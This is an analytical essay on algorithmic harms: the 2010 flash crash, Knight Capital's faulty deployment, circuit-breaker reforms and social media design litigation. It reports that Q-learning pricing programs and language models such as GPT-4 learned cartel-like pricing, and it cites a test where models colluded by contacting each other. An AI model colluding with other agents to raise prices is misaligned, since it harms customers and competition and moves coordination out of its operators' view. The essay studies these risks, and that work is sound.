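Many people blamed high-frequency traders. In a survey that June, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributor to the day's volatility. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010; revised several times) tested that explanation with confidential records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade.

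They sorted the 15,422 accounts active that day by behavior. Sixteen traded enormous amounts but held very little at any time, and the researchers classed these as high-frequency traders. "Fundamental" buyers bought much more than they sold over the day, and "fundamental" sellers did the reverse. "Opportunistic" traders, who include arbitrageurs, fell between these groups. The table shows how many contracts each group bought on balance during the 13-minute fall, and the average for the same minutes on the previous three days. The last row is the remainder, since every purchase is also someone's sale.

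| Group | May 6 | Previous three days |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | −83,599 | −5,310 |
| Fundamental buyers | +49,665 | +4,894 |
| Opportunistic traders | +31,446 | +503 |
| High-frequency traders, market makers and small accounts | +2,488 | −87 |

The high-frequency traders and market makers, the middlemen who normally buy when other buyers are temporarily scarce, absorbed almost none of the selling. They never had the capacity to, since their combined holdings stayed below 6,000 contracts on all four days. The table also shows that the famous sell program's 35,000 contracts were well under half of what fundamental sellers sold in those minutes, so many others were selling too.

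A 2014 revision of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, and described a trading practice that could have this effect. Suppose offers to buy 100 contracts remain at 1,000.00 and more selling is on the way. A fast trader sells 100 contracts to those buyers and immediately offers to buy at 999.75, the next price down. If the price keeps falling, the trader buys the contracts back a quarter point cheaper and earns $1,250. On a calm day this makes a price change happen a few milliseconds sooner, but when prices are already falling it speeds up the fall and gives slower dealers, who lose money each time, more reason to leave the market.

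The evidence that this habit deepened the crash is less clear. High-frequency traders made 55% of the sales that used up the last 100 offers at a price on the three days before the crash, but only 39% on the day itself. The version that Kirilenko and colleagues published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017 leads with a more modest result, that these traders, unlike slower market makers, did not change how they traded when prices fell.

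The fast programs followed the same pattern as on any other day, and that pattern was harmless until liquidity in the market fell. This is more unsettling than a malfunction would be, because even thorough testing the day before would have given no reason to expect Thursday's crash.

A crash of this type could also happen with human dealers and no computers. Kirilenko and colleagues draw on an economic model by Huang and Wang in which being constantly present in the market is costly for dealers, so they hold too little in reserve. A large enough sale then overwhelms them, even though the asset's value hasn't changed. The programs compressed this failure into minutes, which left people very little time to step in.

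### The trader in Hounslow

In April 2015, five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a 37-year-old who traded from Hounslow in west London. The US government alleged that his market manipulation had contributed to the crash. Fortune (2015) reported that US regulators had never before alleged that manipulation played a part in it.

Sarao was charged with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give others a false picture of supply or demand. According to the complaint (CFTC, 2015), he had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The software kept moving the orders to stay at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to accept them. The complaint alleged that it ran for more than two hours before the crash and put close to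 $200 million of downward pressure on the price. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud (CFTC, *Release Number 7480-16*).

Sarao's guilty plea establishes how he used his orders, but it is poor evidence of their effect on the market. Aldrich and colleagues studied every order in the E-mini to the millisecond and found that large order imbalances as far from the current price as his had almost no relationship with later price movements. They call it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash, and think the sell program and the unsettled market explain it well enough. The CFTC's figures also support this view, since Sarao ran the software on more than 400 trading days and the market collapsed like this on only one of them.

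Still, Aldrich and colleagues can't rule out that some firm's program was monitoring those distant orders specifically and left the market because of them, since outsiders have never seen the code that was trading that day. The researchers also compared the day with August 9, 2011, when markets were similarly strained and the exchange handled a record number of messages, but prices didn't collapse. Stress and heavy automated traffic are evidently not enough to cause a crash.

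Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* explains why the search for a culprit may be misguided. It compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, "both interactively complex and tightly coupled". This means that the parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully trace, and trouble in one part spreads before anyone can isolate it. An ordinary order placed at the wrong time can therefore set off a disaster.

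### Knight Capital's old code

Apart from their speed, the flash crash and the collapse of Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, on August 1, 2012 have little in common, though people often mention them together.

Knight was updating the software that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once activated that function. When the market opened, orders carrying the signal reached the eighth server and activated the old function.

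That function was supposed to break a large order into small ones and stop once they had filled it. But years earlier Knight had moved the part of the code that counted filled orders, so the function kept sending small orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million and survived only because other firms rescued it. Before trading began, its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

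Knight's failure did not involve a proxy objective or an unexpected reaction from other firms' programs. Its program lacked a feedback loop that would have made it stop, whereas the flash crash involved a feedback loop with too much gain. Knight is a good example of careless deployment, and people may deploy AI systems carelessly too. But it is not evidence that optimizers pursue the wrong ends, and including it for that reason in a list of AI warning signs makes the case look stronger than it is.

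### What writers on AI take from the crash

Nick Bostrom describes the flash crash in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*. He calls it a digression, because the programs were not especially intelligent and the danger they created is of a different kind from the one his book is about, but he still draws three lessons from it. Simple parts can interact in unexpected ways. A program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed, as the sell program did when trading volume stopped being a good sign of willing buyers. And since such events can move too fast for people to respond, safeguards have to be in place beforehand and work automatically, as the exchange's five-second pause did.

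The evidence best fits the second lesson, which is another example of the proxy problem. Volume was used as a proxy for the presence of buyers, and the SEC and CFTC staff reached the same conclusion about volume. This lesson also complicates the popular view that the crash happened without any program having a bad goal. Waddell & Reed's program, like the volume rule described earlier, ignored price and so was misaligned with its user. The company had better tools and had used them before, so part of the cause was a person's choice on an afternoon when the market was already doing badly.

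Bostrom's third lesson assumes that the trading pause worked, which is likely but not settled. Aldrich and colleagues found that some reports of share trades reached the market later and later as the crash went on. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds, at which point the late reports began to be labeled as delayed. Traders may have come back because they could trust their data again. The researchers call this explanation tentative, and the SEC and CFTC staff did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash. The firms that shut down one by one are a bigger problem for the lesson, because their safeguards were also automatic and installed beforehand.

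More recent writing focuses on Bostrom's first lesson. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) use the crash to illustrate what they call destabilizing dynamics, where systems that adapt to each other get caught in a feedback loop that nobody designed. They worry that such loops will appear in more places as companies deploy AI agents that interact with other agents. The book-price loop, which also shows how little intelligence is required, is arguably the better illustration because both rules and the whole chain of events are public.

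This is good evidence that some harmful mechanisms don't depend on how clever a system is, but much weaker evidence that cleverer systems would make things worse. A pricing program with any data on what textbooks normally cost would have stopped raising the price long before it reached $23 million, and a better sell program would have slowed down when the price collapsed. But the high-frequency traders were the most sophisticated participants in the E-mini, and their skill at getting rid of risk quickly left the market without enough buyers to slow the fall. The two cases suggest that better judgment in one program helps when that program's own rule is at fault, but may not help when each program is protecting itself at the others' expense.

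In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (2025), Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller focus on how people deploy programs without knowing which other programs they will meet. They propose that operators register their systems, that governments license some deployments, and that someone monitor how the systems interact. Aldrich and colleagues complain that analysts have no access to the specifications of the programs that were trading during the flash crash, so a register would have made the crash easier to explain. But the E-mini was already one of the best-recorded markets in the world, with a single exchange and an account number on every trade, and specialists were still arguing about the cause six years later. Knowing every program's rule doesn't reveal how strongly the whole system amplifies a disturbance, and that gain can double in a few hours when buyers leave.

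All of these writers are extrapolating from a setting where failure was unusually easy to contain and reverse. The programs could only place, change and cancel orders. One exchange could halt all trading in the E-mini, and the authorities could declare the worst trades void that evening. The crash had not harmed the companies whose shares were falling, so investors had an obvious reason to buy once they had checked their data. Nobody died, and most prices recovered within the hour. A loop between programs that control electricity or medical supplies might amplify a disturbance just as strongly without any of these remedies, because the authorities could not undo the harm from a blackout afterwards.

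The flash crash is a poor illustration of a gradual loss of human control, though some writers treat it as a precedent for one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), a well-known version of that worry, argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government little by little as AI takes over the work that made institutions depend on them. The crash was sudden, everyone noticed it, and it ended almost as quickly as it began.

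According to the joint report on the 2010 flash crash, some firms went back to trading by hand when their automated systems stopped. Volume had risen nearly tenfold, so they could trade only some of the shares they usually covered. People had done this work for the whole market for decades, but firms automated it because computers were faster and cheaper. By 2010, they no longer had enough human traders to take over.

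## Pricing and trading programs that learn to collude

The programs involved in the 2010 crash were, as far as anyone knows, following rules that people had written. Pricing programs that learn from experience can fail in another way. In experiments, programs given only the goal of making money have learned to charge the high prices a cartel would, although nobody wrote that strategy and the programs can't make agreements. Economists call this algorithmic collusion. Unlike a crash, it can last, and the owners profit while their customers pay more.

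### Two programs and fifteen prices

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the experiment that made the subject famous. Two programs sold similar products to simulated customers. In every period, each program chose one of 15 prices, and each unit cost 1 to make. The table shows the sellers' dilemma, with profits per 100 potential customers calculated from the experiment's demand formula.

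| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

The competitive price is 1.47, because when both sellers charge it, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. A single company that owned both products would charge 1.92. Two separate sellers would both prefer that higher price, but each can earn more for a while by undercutting the other.

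The programs used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each one kept a table of scores, one for every price it could choose after every pair of prices from the period before, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 scores. A score estimates the total profit to come, and after each period the program updated one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit now + δ × best score available next)

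α sets how fast new results replace old ones, and the discount factor δ sets how much later profits count. At first the programs picked prices at random, then they experimented less and less until they always chose the price with the highest score.

To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues compared the programs' profits with the two extremes:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

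A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. With the figures in the table, a seller earning 32 would have a Δ of 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average Δ was between 70% and 90%. In the most closely studied setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. Both programs had been charging 1.78, and the other typically responded by dropping its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases, which suggests that the programs had learned to punish undercutting. Programs that gave little weight to future profits, or had no record of past prices, stayed close to competitive pricing, which fits that reading.

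### Punishment or habit?

An October 2026 audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, casts doubt on whether the programs learn to punish price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and then switched off their learning. The high prices appeared again, and so did the drop and recovery after a forced price cut. But in 960 pairs, the other program also cut its price after a forced *increase*, which a program punishing price cuts would have no reason to do. In 914 pairs, play returned to the same pattern from every possible combination of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

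Calvano and colleagues had also seen these universal recoveries and interpreted them as a sign of robust cooperation. They also argued that prices do not merely drift back to a resting point. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut further before prices recovered, which makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as drift.

In the audit, a one-period price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as in the original test. The most damaging result came when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible way to exploit each partner, which raised profits by 17.5% on average. This suggests that prices stayed high because the programs had never found the profitable way to undercut each other.

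The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Calvano and colleagues found that in about half of their pairs, each program was playing its best response to the other, and that programs in the remaining pairs lost very little by not doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those figures, yet in all but one of their pairs, at least one program could have gained by changing its strategy. They trained their programs on a different schedule, which may explain part of the difference.

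*Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives the usual names for the two possibilities. Collusion is "genuine" if rewards and punishments keep prices high, and "spurious" if the programs simply fail to discover a profitable price cut. Customers pay the same either way. More capable programs would find the profitable cut, which would end spurious collusion, but genuine collusion would survive and they might reach it sooner.

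There is some evidence for that last possibility. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) examines more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market. In some runs, these algorithms learned collusive prices much faster than Q-learning does, and each program's strategy was a best response to the other's.

### German gas stations

Simulations can't show whether pricing programs collude against real customers. The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German gas stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority, which helps drivers find cheap fuel but also lets software track competitors' prices minute by minute.

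Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, describes four signs: how often a station changes its prices, how fast it reacts to rivals, and how strongly it responds to crude oil prices and to local weather. The researchers counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

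Well-run stations might both buy pricing software and earn more for other reasons. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted, since a head office's decision to support new software shouldn't depend on one station's manager. They estimated that adoption raised profit margins by about 15%. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when all of them adopted, but did not rise when only some did.

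A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues reports that in markets with two gas stations, prices rose by about 4 cents per liter, or 2 euros on a 50-liter tank, when both stations adopted pricing programs. Margins began to rise only about a year after adoption, as one would expect if the programs had to learn. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

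The researchers never saw which stations had the software, which is an obvious weakness. They inferred adoption partly from how quickly stations reacted to rivals, so it is partly true by definition that adopters react quickly. But that doesn't explain why adopters would react faster only to price cuts. The estimates also changed as the researchers refined their method. The estimated rise in margins in two-station markets went from nearly 30% in a July 2020 draft to 38% six months later. In every version, though, margins in these markets rose only where both stations had adopted the software.

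It is less clear that the software learned to do this. Rival stations may have bought the same product, which could coordinate their prices, or a vendor may have programmed it to match every price cut. Either would make undercutting pointless without the software having to learn anything. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by the companies involved. The study is therefore good evidence that pricing software can raise prices by weakening competition, but weaker evidence that the software learned to do so.

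### Language models as price setters

Unlike Q-learning programs, which start with no knowledge and need a very long time to train, language models can set prices without further training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in Calvano's simulated market. In each period, a model received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was a machine. The models could communicate only through their prices.

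Within 300 periods, prices settled well above the competitive level, but how far above depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. A prompt that repeated that profit was important led to near-monopoly profits, while one that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales volume led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

The models' notes suggest that they kept prices high to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by about as much.

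Fish and colleagues say this behavior is consistent with rewards and punishments, but the punishments were mild. Even with the prompt that produced the highest prices, a competitor's price that was 10 cents lower was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent in the next period. When they paired a model using that prompt with one using the other prompt, the second model charged less and earned more. A company whose model was charging cartel-like prices could apparently have earned more by rewriting a few lines of the prompt.

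In February 2026 they repeated the test of the high-price prompt with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. The average price was 1.79, again well above 1.47, and the average profit was 27.2, for a Δ of 43%. The tendency had persisted through two years of rapid progress, but GPT-4 had come closer to monopoly profits with the same prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the newer models also had a different memory system.

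Other experiments gave the models more ways to cooperate. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), models that sold several products divided the market between themselves. Fish and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs, an AI testing company, in which models colluded by contacting each other.

Real deployments are still too new to provide much evidence. Fish and colleagues note that airlines, including Delta, have recently adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that there is no large-scale public field data yet. It also notes that most experiments use identical or nearly identical models, whereas real competitors may use quite different ones.

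### Traders that hold back

Traders in financial markets can collude by trading less. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates speculators that have private information about an asset's value and trade by reinforcement learning. When a speculator trades heavily, the price moves towards the asset's true value, and the private information becomes less profitable. The speculators earn more in total if they all hold back, but each can gain by trading a little more than the rest.

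The simulated traders learned to trade less aggressively, and Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. One is a price trigger. The programs trade cautiously until the price moves in a way that suggests someone has traded aggressively for extra profit. They then trade aggressively themselves for a time, which wipes out the gains from cheating. This is close to what Calvano and colleagues described.

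Trading programs can also come to collude because they all make the same mistake in learning, which Fair Observer calls "homogenized learning biases". For example, a program might try a large trade, lose money through bad luck and avoid large trades from then on, so it never gets the results that would show they are usually profitable. A misleadingly good result is corrected sooner, because the program repeats the trade and learns its real value. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade too cautiously and earn cartel profits without any threat of punishment.

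Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. This is a fair point about language and may matter in court. But whatever the behavior is called, Dou and colleagues find that it makes markets less competitive and less efficient.

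### How far the laboratory results carry

The most common objection is that the programs take too long to learn to collude. Calvano's programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a strategy. At one price change an hour, that would take decades, and no company would wait that long. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise much earlier, that companies can train programs in simulations before using them, and that financial markets can produce millions of interactions within days. Language models have largely removed this objection, since they needed fewer than 300 periods.

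Collusion learned in advance depends on the partner a program trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had not trained together, the rise in prices above the competitive level shrank by 80%. Calvano and colleagues found a similar collapse, but they let the programs keep learning, and the new pairs recovered much of their profit in less than a tenth of the original training time.

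The simulated markets are also simple, with a few sellers and fairly predictable customers. Δ fell below 60% when Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which a neural-network version of Q-learning colluded sooner than the original but less profitably. With ten sellers, the neural-network version's prices were only slightly above the competitive level.

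Results also depend heavily on the choice of algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a simple game in which one type of learner always ends up cooperating and another never does. It adds that most of the research is about Q-learning, although there is no evidence that companies widely use it to set prices. The German study partly answers these objections because it measured real prices, regardless of the software used.

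This evidence best supports claim (b) in the argument about advanced AI, that the mechanisms don't depend on how clever a system is. Q-learning programs, each a table of 3,375 numbers, and large language models both ended up charging too much in the same market. But they may have got there in different ways, because the language models had been trained on text about price wars and the Q-learning programs had not.

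The German study also supports (a), because drivers actually paid more. But station owners wanted higher margins and got them, so the software was misaligned only with drivers' interests and the public interest in competition.

How well this evidence supports (c), that more capable systems will do the same and worse, depends on how the programs come to collude. Collusion through faulty learning should fade as programs improve, while collusion through credible threats could become faster and harder to break. GPT-5.2's lower profits don't show which is happening, because a more capable model might charge less either because it recognizes that a threat is empty or because it is worse at coordinating with its rival.

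## How the harms were noticed and corrected

Regulators fixed the stock market much faster than anyone has fixed social media feeds. On the evening of the 2010 flash crash, the exchanges agreed which trades to cancel, and the SEC approved a new safeguard five weeks later. Facebook's staff were proposing changes to its ranking by 2019, but no jury blamed the design of a social media platform for harm to a user until March 2026.

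### Price limits for shares

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows trading when prices move too far. The US stock market already had one in 2010, but it applied only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10%, and in the crash the index fell less than that. No rule at the time paused trading in an individual stock on every exchange at once.

In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for large companies' shares whose price moved 10% within five minutes. In November it banned the penny placeholder bids that had matched with real orders during the crash. A stricter system called "limit up-limit down" replaced these pauses in 2013. It forbids trades too far from a share's average price over the last five minutes, usually more than 5% away for large companies. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.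 Accenture had been trading at $39.98, so a 5% band would have blocked any sale below about $37.98 until the average moved down.

The exchanges also tightened the rule for halting the whole market. All US share trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The index was down about 8.6% at its lowest point in the flash crash, so today's rule would have stopped trading.

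Later events tested these safeguards and exposed some gaps.

| Event | What happened | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2014, US government bonds | Yields plunged and recovered within 12 minutes | The new rules covered only shares |
| August 24, 2015, US shares and funds | Prices collapsed at the opening | More than 1,200 pauses added to the disorder |
| October 7, 2016, the pound | Fell about 9% against the dollar, then recovered most of it | A pause in futures may have driven dealers away |
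| March 2020, US shares | Heavy selling as the pandemic spread | Four market-wide halts worked as planned |
| May 2, 2022, European shares | A bank's mistaken order pushed Stockholm's main index down about 8% | The bank's own controls blocked only part of the order |

The new rules performed worst on 24 August 2015, when the SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of the trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket, because arbitrageurs profit from any gap. When trading in some of the shares stopped, arbitrageurs could not tell what the baskets were worth, and many stayed away. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings, which set off more pauses. The exchanges later changed how shares reopen after a pause.

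Something similar probably happened with the pound in 2016. The futures exchange in Chicago paused trading, and dealers elsewhere who used the futures price as a guide seem to have pulled back from trading without it. Pausing only some of the markets people rely on for prices can make the others harder to trade in.

The market-wide halts of March 2020 were more orderly. The S&P 500 closed below the level that had triggered the halt on three of the four days, but that doesn't mean the rule failed. The bad news was real, and a halt can only give people time to read it and find buyers.

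The European drop of 2022 began when a trader at Citigroup in London, who meant to sell $58 million of shares, entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a program that sells in small batches. The program sold $1.4 billion before the trader canceled the order. A pop-up had listed hundreds of warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without reading them all. At Knight Capital, ten years earlier, staff had also received warnings and not acted on them.

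Safeguards can also malfunction. In June 2024 a software fault produced wrong price bands for dozens of US shares, and Berkshire Hathaway's main shares appeared to lose more than 99% of their value. The New York Stock Exchange canceled those trades.

Markets still have sudden swings that these rules don't cover. On April 7, 2025, US shares jumped within minutes on a false report of a pause in new tariffs, then fell back when the White House denied it. The market-wide rule applies only to falls. On October 10, 2025, after a new tariff threat, software at cryptocurrency exchanges closed more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money in about a day. Each forced sale pushed prices down further and triggered others, and these exchanges have no common circuit breaker.

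The reforms have made it much harder for a large company's shares to trade at a penny, but they haven't ended flash crashes. When the rules backfired, regulators revised them. It is hard to say how much calmer the reforms have made markets, because nobody can see how the same trading days would have gone without them.

### From internal warnings to a verdict

The response to harms from social media feeds has been much slower. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health, especially girls'. A group of state attorneys general investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023, according to the Associated Press's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

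The main legal obstacle was Section 230, part of a 1996 US law under which websites are not liable for what their users post. Plaintiffs' lawyers got around it by suing over how the companies had built their products. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts agreed that Section 230 does not automatically protect a company from claims about the design of its products (Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026)).

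The test case in Los Angeles had ended a few weeks earlier. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters for her compulsive use, and said it had worsened her depression and distress about her body. On March 25, 2026, the jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, with Meta to pay 70% and Google, which owns YouTube, the rest. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the companies defended themselves by pointing to abuse in her home, noting that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor, and arguing that no scientific proof shows social media causes mental illness.

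The YouTube part of the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) has seven questions, which cover whether YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", whether it should have warned users of a danger, and whether these failures were a substantial factor in harming KGM. None of them mentions ranking or recommendations. Good Morning America reported that ten of the 12 jurors sided with KGM on every question. But a juror could have answered yes to all seven because of notifications and autoplay alone, so the verdict does not prove that algorithms harm children.

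A "substantial factor" can be one of several causes, and a civil jury only has to find a claim more likely true than not. The jurors couldn't observe the same girl growing up with a chronological feed. The verdict is a careful judgment about one person after five weeks of evidence, but it can't replace an experiment on the effects of ranking.

The internal documents at the trial are better evidence of who wanted what. One argued that winning over teenagers meant bringing them in as "tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13. Both documents support the view that the product was doing what its owner wanted. Zuckerberg told the jury that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

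Mike Masnick rejects the legal theory in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). He asks readers to imagine an Instagram that shows only videos of paint drying, with the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations. He argues that nobody would get hooked, so the harm must come from the content, which Section 230 protects. The example shows that these features are harmless without something worth watching, but not that they add nothing when the content is gripping. A slot machine that never paid out wouldn't hook anyone either, but the design of a machine that does pay out still matters.

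The verdict may be overturned. The trial judge refused the companies a new trial in June 2026, and both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor who has long defended Section 230, said in Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* that the trials might be "entirely vaporized" on appeal. Even if the verdict stands, it does not bind other courts, though it puts pressure on companies that face well over a thousand similar cases.

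### What Meta agreed to change

The states' own trial began in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and ended eight days later when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) points out that, because of the deal, Zuckerberg never testified there and the jury never reached a verdict. With a separate Texas agreement, the total could reach about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

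Meta will pay the 47 states and their partners up to $17.1 billion over ten years. That averages $1.7 billion a year, or about three days of Meta's 2025 revenue. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $5 billion of the total depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and the Massachusetts announcement list the main changes for users under 18:

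- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift, falling to one hour if rivals agree to similar terms
- a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, widening to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if rivals agree
- no notifications at night or during school hours
- no like counts and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and after 60 and 90 minutes in total
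- prompts offering to turn off autoplay and the personalized feed

An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public probably won't see the data.

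Most of these terms restrict when and for how long teenagers can use the apps. They barely change what the ranking program optimizes. Infinite scroll stays, and the personalized feed stays on unless a teenager turns it off. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this amounts to setting minimums for some things the proxy omits, such as sleep, without changing the proxy. This is probably the more practical approach, since a court can check whether an app opens at 3 a.m. much more easily than a scoring formula with hundreds of inputs.

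The settlement is also weak evidence about harm, because even a small chance of a huge loss is a good reason to settle. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that figure very unlikely. Jackson reports that some critics think the states won concessions that would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them.

### European rules on addictive design

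The European Union can act on a platform's design without first proving that it injured a particular child. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to users' well-being, and allows fines of up to 6% of annual worldwide revenue.

In 2024 TikTok withdrew a version of its app that rewarded people for watching videos, after the European Commission opened a case against it. The Commission also began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior in children. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalized recommender. A preliminary finding is an accusation that the company can answer, and it imposes no changes by itself. But this one goes further than the American settlement because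 the Commission treats the recommender as part of the problem.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

Changing a recommender's surroundings can have odd results if the recommender keeps learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps that was meant to get people to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most of them under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

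The campaign ran for eight days in spring 2022. For a random 10% of users, the app added a bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one clip, so each person got at most one boosted video in a feed of about 400 a day. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others who had the ordinary feed.

During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% *higher* in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. Only about 18% of that group received a clip, compared with 2% of the other group. If the whole effect came from the extra 16% who received a clip, each of them increased their late-night use by about 93% of the overall average. They were probably already heavier late-night users, so their own use would have grown by less than 93%.

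The effect outlasted the campaign, with late-night use staying 3.6% to 6.9% higher for the next eight weeks and total use almost 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the way people responded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it estimates a 5% chance that a user will watch celebrity videos, and it shows only videos with at least a 10% chance. If the real chance is 30%, the estimate stays wrong because the recommender never shows the user any celebrity videos. The bonus puts one in the feed, the user watches it, and the estimate rises. After that, the recommender shows similar videos without the bonus.

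Changes in the feeds fit this explanation. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was about 4% higher than in the comparison group and anime's was about 2.5% higher, while the shares for books and news were lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch the videos the app recommended, which suggests that it was choosing better videos within each one.

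The researchers think that the campaign corrected the recommender's inaccurate estimates of what people liked, and that people used the app more because the feed suited them better. They suggest that companies could run such campaigns to discover hidden tastes, though they admit that this conflicts with the aim of getting people to sleep.

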